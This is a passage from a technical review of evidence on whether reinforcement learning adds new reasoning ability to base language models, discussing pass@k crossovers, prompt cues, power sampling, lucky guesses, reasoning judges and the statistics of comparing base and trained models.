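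Other experiments support the sharpening view more directly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models and found that the trained models rarely solved problems that their starting models had failed in all eight attempts. With so few attempts, the test should have overstated how common new ability was. However, Yang's measure subtracts the problems that only the starting model solved, so it can hide gains in the same way as pass@k.

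The results from Abdulsalam and colleagues are harder to explain as chance, because 32,768 samples drawn across the hardest problems before training contained no correct answer. But sampling can't prove that the probability of a correct answer was zero, so whether a newly solved problem counts as a new ability depends partly on the success rate used as a threshold. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach if the model's success rate on it is above a small value, typically between one in 1,000 and one in 100. If training raises the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two, the problem is newly solvable by that standard. A researcher who drew 100,000 samples would expect about ten correct answers from the base model and could call the same change sharpening.

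## The view that ordinary sampling underrates base models

Both sides of the dispute usually measure a base model with one prompt and one decoding rule. Some researchers object that this can underrate the model. If a different prompt or decoding rule would get more correct answers from the same weights, and the extra answers are not lucky guesses or memorised, then the model already had the ability and the original score was only a lower bound. On this view, part of the gain credited to RLVR is the difference between a badly prompted model and a well prompted one. Pass@k curves have the same weakness, because every sample on a curve comes from the same prompt.

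The argument works only if the help reveals ability that the model already had. An instruction to put the answer on the last line adds no mathematics, but a worked solution to a nearly identical problem gives away part of the answer. Many methods fall in between, so each should be judged by how much information about the solutions it adds. Extra computation is a separate kind of help that also has to be counted. For a fair comparison, the trained model should get the same help, since it may be just as badly prompted.

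### Templates and worked examples

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% with the R1 template, 26.5% with Qwen's own mathematics template, and 38.2% with no template. The templates contain no mathematics, so the differences can't come from mathematical ability that a template added.

The choice of template changes how much reinforcement learning appears to add. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the R1 template, with Qwen's template and with no template. It started at 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with none, and with suitable training problems every run ended near 40%. The apparent gain was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template but about 7 with no template. The researchers concluded that an unsuitable template destroys ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds. Their 7-billion-parameter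 model, Oat-Zero-7B, scored 51.4% after training with Qwen's template. That is 25 points above the base model with the same template, but only 13 above the base model with no template.

No template suits every model, so an evaluator has to search for a good prompt separately for each base model. The Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to attempt an answer with the R1 template than without it, while Qwen2.5 models always attempted one without a template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports large differences between templates for Qwen2.5-32B-Base.

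Worked examples give a model more information than a template does, because they show both the form of an answer and a style of reasoning. Their effect varies just as much. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that four worked examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 0.5% to 18.7%. Without the examples, 94% of its responses contained no answer that the grader could extract, so most of the gain probably came from format. Four examples could hardly have taught the model all the subjects in the test. The same examples slightly lowered Olmo-3-7B's score, from 42.2% to 38.8%. In the template experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8% with worked examples, compared with 38.2% with no template. A few-shot score is therefore no more reliable as an estimate of latent capability than a score without examples.

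### Two opening tokens

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the model much less help. They noticed that 50% of Olmo-3-7B's correct responses on MATH-500 began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. (The prompt ended without a full stop, so the model often supplied one.) To test whether the opening mattered, they wrote the first one or two tokens of the response and let the model continue. They call such an opening a token cue.

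They searched for cues without using any correct answers. A beam search, which extends the most probable openings one token at a time and discards the rest, proposed 20 openings of up to two tokens. It ranked them by their average probability over 30 MATH training problems. For each opening, the researchers then sampled 16 responses to each problem and measured how far the final answers agreed. If a fraction p(a) of the responses gives the answer a, the entropy of the answers is

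H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

which is 0 bits when all 16 agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. Missing answers counted as one more category, and the procedure rejected any opening that made them much more common. It then chose the opening with the lowest average entropy, on the same reasoning as majority voting.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", with an entropy of 0.44 bits compared with 1.46 for no cue. The researchers later tried 500 openings on MATH-500, and the chosen one came within 1.1 points of the best. For Qwen3-14B's base model, the search chose "Alright" and a comma. Choosing one of 20 candidates conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, and that information came from the model's own answers. So little information seems unlikely to supply mathematical ability.

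The next table shows single-sample accuracy, averaged over 32 samples per problem. The trained Olmo model is the Allen Institute's release, produced by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers trained the Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on MATH.

| Model and test set | Base | Base with cue | RL-trained | RL-trained with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
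| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 34.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, HumanEval | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% | 83.4% |

With the two-token cue, the base models were about as accurate on MATH-500 as the models trained with reinforcement learning. The cue made little difference to the trained models on mathematics (last column), because training had already taught them to open with it. In the researchers' own training runs, the probability of the cue rose from 14% to 65% for Olmo-3-7B and from 4% to 58% for Qwen3-14B.

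When the Olmo base model continued openings written by the trained model, it scored 77.7% on MATH-500. The trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, close to the 41.7% the base model scored on its own. On these problems, then, reinforcement learning helped mostly by improving how the model began its answers.

The result is weaker on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the trained Olmo model still scored 12 points higher than the cued base model. In Zhang and colleagues' token-replacement experiment, also on AIME problems, forcing the opening word recovered only 35% of the gain from training. Competition problems seem to require good decisions later in the solution as well.

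Evaluations can also underrate trained models. The released Olmo model scored 75.0% with the prompt used in its training, but 52.8% with a common prompt that asks for a boxed answer. The cue raised the second score to 77.5%. An evaluator who gave only the base model a carefully chosen opening could make reinforcement learning look useless or even harmful.

### Cues raise pass@k too

A cue can raise pass@k at moderate k as well as accuracy with one sample, even though the base model will sometimes find the good opening by itself given enough attempts. On AIME 2024, the cue raised the Qwen3-14B base model's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%, or about seven more problems out of 30. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@16 from 24.9% to 43.2%.

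This affects the comparisons that the sharpening debate depends on. The RL-trained Qwen model had a pass@16 of 57.5% on AIME 2024, which was 20 points ahead of the base model under ordinary sampling but 4 points behind the base model with the cue. The two-token cue therefore removed nearly all of the trained model's apparent advantage in coverage, though a 4-point lead is only about one problem, too small to say that the base model won.

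The size of the effect makes sense because the model rarely produces the cue unaided. On the 30 MATH problems in the search, Qwen3-14B assigned a probability of 3.9% to opening with "Alright" and a comma. If AIME problems are similar, about 400 ordinary samples would contain 16 with that opening. The model could have sampled the same solutions without the cue, but 16 attempts with it are equivalent to a few hundred without it. A pass@k curve drawn from the plain prompt therefore understates the base model most at small and moderate k, and with a better opening the crossover with a trained model might come at a smaller k.

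The improvement is smaller where ordinary sampling already does well. Pass@16 rose only from 94.0% to 95.4% for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, and it fell from 82.1% to 79.6% for Olmo-3-32B on AIME 2024, a difference well within the noise.

### Is it only longer reasoning?

The cue raised Olmo-3-7B's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so the gain might have come from extra computation. In one test of this, Wang and colleagues kept the full stop and blank line but replaced "Okay" with a random token. All five random tokens they tried made responses longer than the reasoning cue did, but accuracy stayed between 33% and 47%. In another test, they cut every response off at various lengths and graded what remained. The cued model was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, and it reached the trained model's accuracy with about half the token limit.

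In another comparison, the extra tokens were used for majority voting instead. Without the cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine samples to match one cued response, which took 6.7 times as many tokens. Response length therefore explains at most part of the gain.

A more elaborate search for a prompt also did worse. The researchers adapted GEPA, an optimiser in which a second language model reads graded attempts and proposes better wording. Unlike the cue search, GEPA had access to the correct answers. In one run on Olmo-3-7B, its final prompt was "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which gave 67.0% on MATH-500. An evaluator who stopped there could reasonably have thought the search was thorough, but would have underestimated the model by 11 points.

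### Where cues fail

The opening chosen for Qwen3-14B lowered its HumanEval score from 86.3% to 82.6% and the trained model's from 88.7% to 83.4%. The search had used only mathematics problems, so it probably chose an opening that suits a proof or calculation but not a short program. The opening it chose for a different prompt raised the HumanEval score from 83.1% to 87.4%. Pass@16 hardly changed in either case, so the openings affected how often Qwen wrote a working program, but not which problems it could solve.

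Llama-3.1-8B is a more serious exception. No opening the researchers tried raised its MATH-500 score above 2%, and when the prompt included worked examples, every cue lowered its score. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes solutions without a cue, the best cue added less than three points. A better opening may exist, so these results don't show that Llama lacks the ability, but they make it implausible that the right two tokens would turn every base model into a reasoner.

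### Why "Chicken" can work as well as "Okay"

The Olmo training data may explain these differences. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the mid-training mix, so the model may have learned it as a label for that kind of text. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mix of 10 billion tokens and trained Olmo-3-7B on it, starting from the model as it was before mid-training.

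| MATH-500 accuracy after mid-training | Opening with "Okay" | Opening with "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced with "Chicken" | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Same, with "Okay" then put before short questions | 0.2% | 40.1% |

With the original data, opening with "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, but after the edit it led the model to solve the given problem. "Okay" kept its effect in the second row, probably because the model had already learned some of the association in pretraining. In the third version, the researchers replaced the label "Question" on short exercises with "Okay", which led the model to write a new question instead of a solution. When they repeated the first edit on the full 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9%.

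They did the same with an instruction in the prompt. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the model scored 16.5% on MATH-500 with the prompt "Think duck duck goose", compared with 14.9% with "Think step by step". A prompt can therefore work without describing what the model does in response.

This is the best evidence that cues reveal ability rather than supply it, because a word about poultry contains no information about algebra. Much of the ability came from Olmo's mid-training data, which already contained many traces written by reasoning models. That is partly why a cue can make Olmo behave like an RL-trained model, so the result is weak evidence about models pretrained on ordinary text alone. Llama-3.1-8B may be closer to such a model.

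### Power sampling

A different approach leaves the prompt alone and changes the way of choosing tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether one could get the benefit of sharpening without any training. If p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a complete response x, their method aims to sample from

p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With α = 4, the value they preferred, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This target is called the power distribution.

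Sampling at a temperature of 1/α differs from sampling from the power distribution because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with token A 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. Otherwise it begins with token B and splits evenly between three continuations, each with a total probability of 20%. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so the response begins with A 57% of the time. A temperature of 1/2 squares the probabilities of the first token alone, giving weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so the response begins with A only 31% of the time. The power distribution therefore gives more weight than low temperature does to a token that leads to one likely continuation rather than several less likely ones. Karan and Du argue that this matters in reasoning, where one plausible but wrong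 step can spoil everything after it.

Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. The procedure builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, and decides whether to keep the new version x′ or the old version x. It accepts the new one with probability

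min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The q terms correct for the fact that the procedure proposes some rewrites more often than others. If the base model writes the proposals at a temperature of 1, the formula simplifies to (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1), so with α = 4 a rewrite half as probable as the original survives one time in eight. Karan and Du in fact drew proposals at a temperature of 1/4. They made ten attempts at rewriting after each block and then moved on to the next.

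| Model and test set | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on HumanEval, though the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500. An evaluator could therefore have closed much of the gap between the base model and its GRPO-trained version by lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. Power sampling's pass@k on MATH-500 was higher than the base model's at small k but the same at large k, so the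 method produced the model's correct answers in fewer samples without adding new ones.

The method uses no answer key and keeps only text that the base model wrote, so it reveals ability in the strict sense. However, it uses a lot of computation. Karan and Du estimate that it uses 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary response, for an average length of 679 tokens. With a fixed block size, this multiple grows in proportion to length, so a response of 10,000 tokens would use about 130 times as many. The trained models in the table were not given this extra computation.

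Several papers tried to reduce the computation this method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) drops the rewriting and estimates the weight of each candidate token from a few sampled continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) runs many partial responses in parallel and duplicates the promising ones. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain about the next token.

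Later tests have given the idea weaker support. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Drawing several complete responses and keeping the best under a suitable score reproduced most of the gains. They then trained a base model to match the power distribution closely, and the improvement was noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's procedure on Qwen3-4B-Base with AIME problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 it scored 10.0%, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, scored 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025 it scored 13.75%, ahead of ordinary sampling at 9.58% but about level with greedy decoding at 13.33%.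 The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a method that favors probable responses will tend to produce more of it. The extra computation gave no clear improvement over greedy decoding on these problems.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further by changing the model itself. Their method, RandOpt, makes thousands of copies of the model, adds small random noise to all the weights in each, and tests the copies on labelled training problems. It keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote over their answers to each new question. RandOpt uses the training problems only to choose among the copies, not to train them.

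With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including the Olmo-3-7B base model. It did not improve a network without pretraining, and it barely improved very small pretrained ones. Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model is surrounded by slightly different versions of itself that are better at particular tasks and typically worse at others.

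The vote gave RandOpt an advantage, because the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison answered each question only once. RandOpt was much less effective with one copy instead of 50. When Gan and Isola also gave the conventionally trained models a 50-sample vote, all of them reached about 79% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and the differences between methods shrank as training continued. Some of RandOpt's gain remained without a vote. Gan and Isola trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on responses from the best 50 copies, and its GSM8K score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the full vote's 76.4%.

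They also examined what had improved. On GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 19.0 points of RandOpt's gain came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in a format the grader rejected, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. GRPO's gain was also a mixture of the two. About three-fifths of RandOpt's improvement therefore came from fixing the answer format, and a better prompt or a more tolerant grader might have achieved that part without changing the weights.

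The other two-fifths is harder to classify. Random noise contains no mathematics, and choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits of information from the labelled problems, less than a short paragraph of text contains. The skill must therefore have come almost entirely from pretraining and instruction tuning. But the original model got those questions wrong, and the breakdown doesn't show how many it could have solved with a different prompt or more attempts. Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with an ordinary majority vote over repeated samples, which it mostly matched or beat, but such a vote misses correct answers that are rare among the samples. RandOpt is therefore stronger evidence that a model needs little further training than it is of what the model can already do without any.

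## How many correct answers are lucky guesses

Automatic marking in mathematics checks only the final answer, so a base model can get credit for a problem it can't solve. The risk is greatest at large k, where one correct answer among hundreds is enough. If many of those correct answers are lucky guesses, pass@k overstates the base model's ability, and some of the crossovers where it overtakes a trained model are weak evidence that it can solve more problems.

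### What guessing alone would score

A uniform guess among the 1,000 possible AIME answers is right once in 1,000 attempts on average, but most guesses are better informed. If a model narrows the answer to 50 plausible values that include the correct one, a uniform guess among them is right 2% of the time. The last row of the table describes a model that guesses this way in one response out of ten and is wrong in the rest.

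| Type of guessing | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 1,000 integers | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| Among 50 plausible values | 2% | 28% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Among 50 values, in one response out of ten | 0.2% | 3% | 40% | 87% |

These baselines do not estimate how often models guess. Real models repeat the same wrong answers, and a model that has misread a problem may never produce the right number. But the baselines show that luck alone could produce a crossover. Suppose a base model reliably solves 40% of AIME problems and guesses uniformly on the rest, while its trained version reliably solves 50% and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the others. The trained model leads by ten points with one sample, the two are level at about 180 samples, and the base model leads 78% to 50% at 1,024.

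### Reading the solutions by hand

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in correct responses to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer each problem many times without reasoning, and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 of 30 problems followed much the same pattern as before.

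| Hardest solved problems | Starting model: at least one valid solution | RLVR-trained model: at least one valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The GSM8K result is good evidence that luck was rare on school arithmetic, because the 95% confidence interval for the share solved without luck is about 80% to 99.9%. For the base model's five out of six on AIME, the interval is much wider, from 36% to 99.6%. The researchers also left out a seventh problem because the response skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether it was valid. The filter had already removed the problems on which luck was most likely, so the AIME result is weak evidence about the full set of 30.

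The check also requires only one valid solution per problem. If one in ten of a model's correct answers to a problem uses sound reasoning, the problem still passes, but the model's real success rate on it is a tenth of the recorded rate. The crossover could then come at a much larger k than the curves show.

Even a valid solution can be hard to define. Yue and colleagues print as correct a response from Qwen2.5-7B to a problem about the possessions of 900 townspeople. The method is right, but the response adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 where the sum is 905. The two errors cancel in a subtraction, so the response still reaches the correct answer, 73. It would pass a check of whether the model knows the method, but not a strict check of every step.

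Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions from Llama and Qwen models for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were more common on harder test sets, and more common in general-purpose models than in mathematical ones. These false positives inflated pass@k much more than they inflated the accuracy of a single answer chosen by a reward model. The models were all instruction-tuned, but the pattern is a concern for base models too, because researchers measure their latent capability using hard problems and large k.

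Luck is a less likely explanation when a model succeeds more often. Yang looked at problems that a starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and its trained version solved more often. In 26 cases, the trained model's solution contained an identifiable decisive step. In 25 of those cases, the starting model had used the same step correctly in one of its own correct responses. These answers therefore usually came from relevant mathematics, but even the lowest success rate here, one in eight, is far above the level at which guessing matters on AIME.

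### CoT-Pass@K

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) uses a language model to check the reasoning, because a study with 1,024 samples per problem produces too many responses for people to read. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as correct only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct, and is otherwise estimated in the same way as pass@k. If 8 of 1,024 samples reach the right answer but only 2 of those have sound reasoning, pass@256 is 90% and CoT-Pass@256 is 44%.

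The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Wen and colleagues prompted it to check each response for calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and missing steps, and then give a yes or no verdict. It judged every response three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a response if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable. If each verdict wrongly accepts a flawed response with probability f, and the errors are independent, the strictest rule accepts it with probability f³. The most lenient rule reduces wrongful rejections in the same way. Wen and colleagues also read some of the responses to problems that had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-Pass@K of zero.

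One of these responses reached the right answer through a wrong argument. The problem, from AIME 2024, concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and that its diagonals crossed somewhere other than the origin, yet it still got the correct answer, 480. Because the model was manipulating the right equation, though under false assumptions, such errors may produce the correct answer much more often than blind guessing among 1,000 integers would.

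Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a true base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which were published after the base model's training cutoff, so the model could not have recalled their answers.

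The other test sets gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could produce sound solutions to most problems with enough attempts, so training made less difference. On Minerva, the trained model did not improve. The researchers attribute this to its training problems, which had integer answers, whereas Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers. They also compared a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a version trained further by RLVR, and found no clear gap on AIME at large k, even under CoT-Pass@K. The distilled model had probably already learned from its teacher how to write sound solutions.

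Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers can favour sound reasoning. They assume that a sound chain of thought is more likely to reach the right answer (with probability α) than an unsound one (with probability β). Suppose that 10% of responses are sound, α is 90% and β is 5%. The average reward is then 0.135, and a third of the correct answers come from unsound reasoning. GRPO compares each reward with this average, so on average it reinforces sound responses, whose mean reward is 0.9, and discourages unsound ones, whose mean reward is 0.05. But a correct response gets the same reinforcement whether or not its reasoning is sound.

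Some flawed reasoning therefore survives training. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and looked at training problems that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge still found errors in about 30% of the correct responses to the median problem. By then the reward provided almost no further training signal on these problems, because nearly every response earned it. Trained models also guess openly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes an RLVR-trained model that failed to finish a geometry problem, cited time constraints and guessed 1. A wrong guess is penalized no more than an admission of failure, so the reward does not discourage guessing.

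### The reliability of the judge

The result on AIME depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) tested what appears to be the same model, under the name R1-Qwen3-8B, on 292 proofs that expert human judges had marked. The model agreed with the human judges 70.7% of the time. Since 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. Two people marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and GPT-5, giving one verdict per proof, agreed with the human judges 89.3% of the time.

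Taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 70.7% to 71.3%. If each verdict independently had a 70.7% chance of being correct on every proof, the vote would have reached about 85%. The judge must therefore repeat many of its mistakes on the same proof, which undermines the calculation behind the three verdicts in CoT-Pass@K. However, the judge may do better on AIME solutions than on these competition proofs, because AIME solutions lead to a number that it can check.

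The judge's errors could bias the comparison in either direction. Wrongly accepted responses would help the base model on problems where it has many lucky answers. If it had 20 such answers and the judge independently had a 10% chance of accepting each, the base model would get credit 88% of the time. Since the trained model stayed ahead, these errors can't have created the gap. Wrongly rejected responses are a more serious problem, because the base model may have only one or two sound solutions to a hard problem while the trained model has hundreds. The judge could also be more likely to accept tidy, fully explained text, which training tends to produce. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may simply have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors.

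A model can also work out an answer properly but write up the solution badly. Dekoninck and colleagues had people check solutions to 2025 competition problems with numerical answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of that accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Models that find such answers in one or a few attempts can't be guessing many of them, so most of o3's rejected solutions were probably incomplete accounts of real work. The same may be true of some of the base model's rejected solutions.

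CoT-Pass@K is therefore moderate evidence that lucky or badly reasoned answers explain much of the base model's recovery on AIME. A stronger judge could answer more of the question and need not be expensive. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched frontier models at grading proofs pass or fail, for 1 to 10% of the price. Requiring a unanimous vote made their acceptances more reliable but rejected more correct proofs than a majority vote did.

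### Requiring repeated success

Another way to discount luck is to require a model to succeed more than once. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its samples. In the paper's example, model A answers every problem correctly half the time, while model B always answers the same half of the problems correctly and never solves the rest.

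| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

Model A leads for τ up to 0.5, and model B leads above that. Pass@k doesn't show this reversal, because model A ties model B at k = 1 and leads at every larger k.

The two measures have an exact relationship. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is the integral of its own derivative, k(1 − τ)^(k−1), from τ = 0 to p. Averaging over problems gives

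pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

where τ runs from 0 to 1. At k = 1 every threshold has equal weight. At k = 1,024, over 99.99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@1,024 depends almost entirely on whether success rates are above zero and hardly at all on how high they are.

Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned starting model, on generated probability problems with only 30 different answers in the test set. It reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples, but guessing uniformly among the 30 answers would reach 98.7% with only 128. On a version of the task that differed from the training problems, the starting model beat its RLVR-trained versions at large k, but its coverage fell sharply when the threshold τ rose from under 1% to 2.5%. The ranking of trained models can also depend on τ. On a set of integration problems, GRPO led a variant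 designed to preserve variety by 66.0% to 62.0% at τ = 0.2, but the variant led by 56.3% to 48.7% at τ = 0.8.

A threshold of 0.2 is too strict for estimating latent capability, because it excludes problems that the model solves rarely but soundly, and reinforcement learning could make those solutions common. A threshold just above the plausible guess rate would work better. On AIME, a 5% threshold would exclude problems where the model guesses among 50 values but keep those it solves one time in ten. Cover@τ still doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reliably reaches the right number by a wrong method gets full credit.

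### Programs that pass weak tests

A program rarely passes every unit test by luck, yet Yue and colleagues found crossovers in code, so lucky guesses can't fully explain them. But Wen and colleagues found that two other RLVR-trained models stayed ahead of their distilled starting model on LiveCodeBench, one of them at every k up to 1,024. At large k, the difference came only from medium and hard problems. Lucky guesses can't easily explain why the two studies disagree, so differences in training or starting models probably matter too.

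In coding tasks, a wrong program can be marked correct because the tests are too weak. For example, a function meant to find the largest number in a list might start with zero as its best value so far. It fails only when every number is negative, so it passes any test set without such a list. EvalPlus added the extra tests in HumanEval+ to catch such errors.

Weak tests cause more error as the number of samples grows. If a model never solves a problem but 0.5% of its programs slip past the tests, the problem appears solved 72% of the time at k = 256. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this effect in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they found that flawed tests can make true accuracy fall with more samples, because false passes become more common among the chosen programs. Suspicious programs are easy to recheck, unlike flawed chains of thought, because evaluators can run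 every accepted program on stronger tests and recalculate pass@k from the same samples.

### Proofs and answers that are hard to guess

Newer mathematics tests make lucky guesses less likely by requiring answers more complex than a small integer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrincipiaBench, a set of 2,558 problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. Some of the problems came from a multiple-choice test. Removing the options lowered o3's score on such questions from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 55.6%, partly because the models had been working backwards from the options.

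Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the average PrincipiaBench scores of three base models by about 10 to 18 points. Better guessing probably doesn't explain gains on answers this complicated, but average scores don't show whether the base models would catch up if given many attempts at each problem. Complicated answers are also harder to mark. In 168 cases where a rule-based checker and o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, o3 was right 94% of the time.

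Other tests are even harder to pass by guessing. *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026) includes a question whose answer is a 25-digit integer, which no feasible number of guesses would find. *ComBench* (2026) uses olympiad combinatorics problems, some of which ask for an explicit construction. A program checks the construction, and the proof is graded separately, so a model can't earn full credit for a valid construction without justifying its answer.

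The proof language Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so no fallible judge is needed. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compares DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL with a version that had the same pretraining but no reinforcement learning. V1.5 was the only widely benchmarked RL-trained Lean prover released with such a counterpart. The study's comparison across provers uses 16 attempts per theorem, whereas most crossovers on mathematics problems with numerical answers appear at tens or hundreds of attempts.

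## Sampling noise and token limits in comparisons of base and trained models

Even if every correct answer rests on sound reasoning, a crossover can result from sampling noise or the limit on response length. At large k, the trained model often trails the base model by only one to three percentage points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) infers a crossover for Qwen3-14B because pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that drop is one problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) develops a statistical test for such claims and applies it to several of the models at the centre of the dispute.

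### A confidence band for the whole curve

Yang runs both models on the same problems and studies the paired difference

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of its starting model

The estimate of D(k) is the average, across problems, of the difference between the two models' pass@k estimates. Pairing the estimates by problem reduces noise because hard problems lower both models' scores, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels in the difference. Separate error bars for the two curves include that variation.

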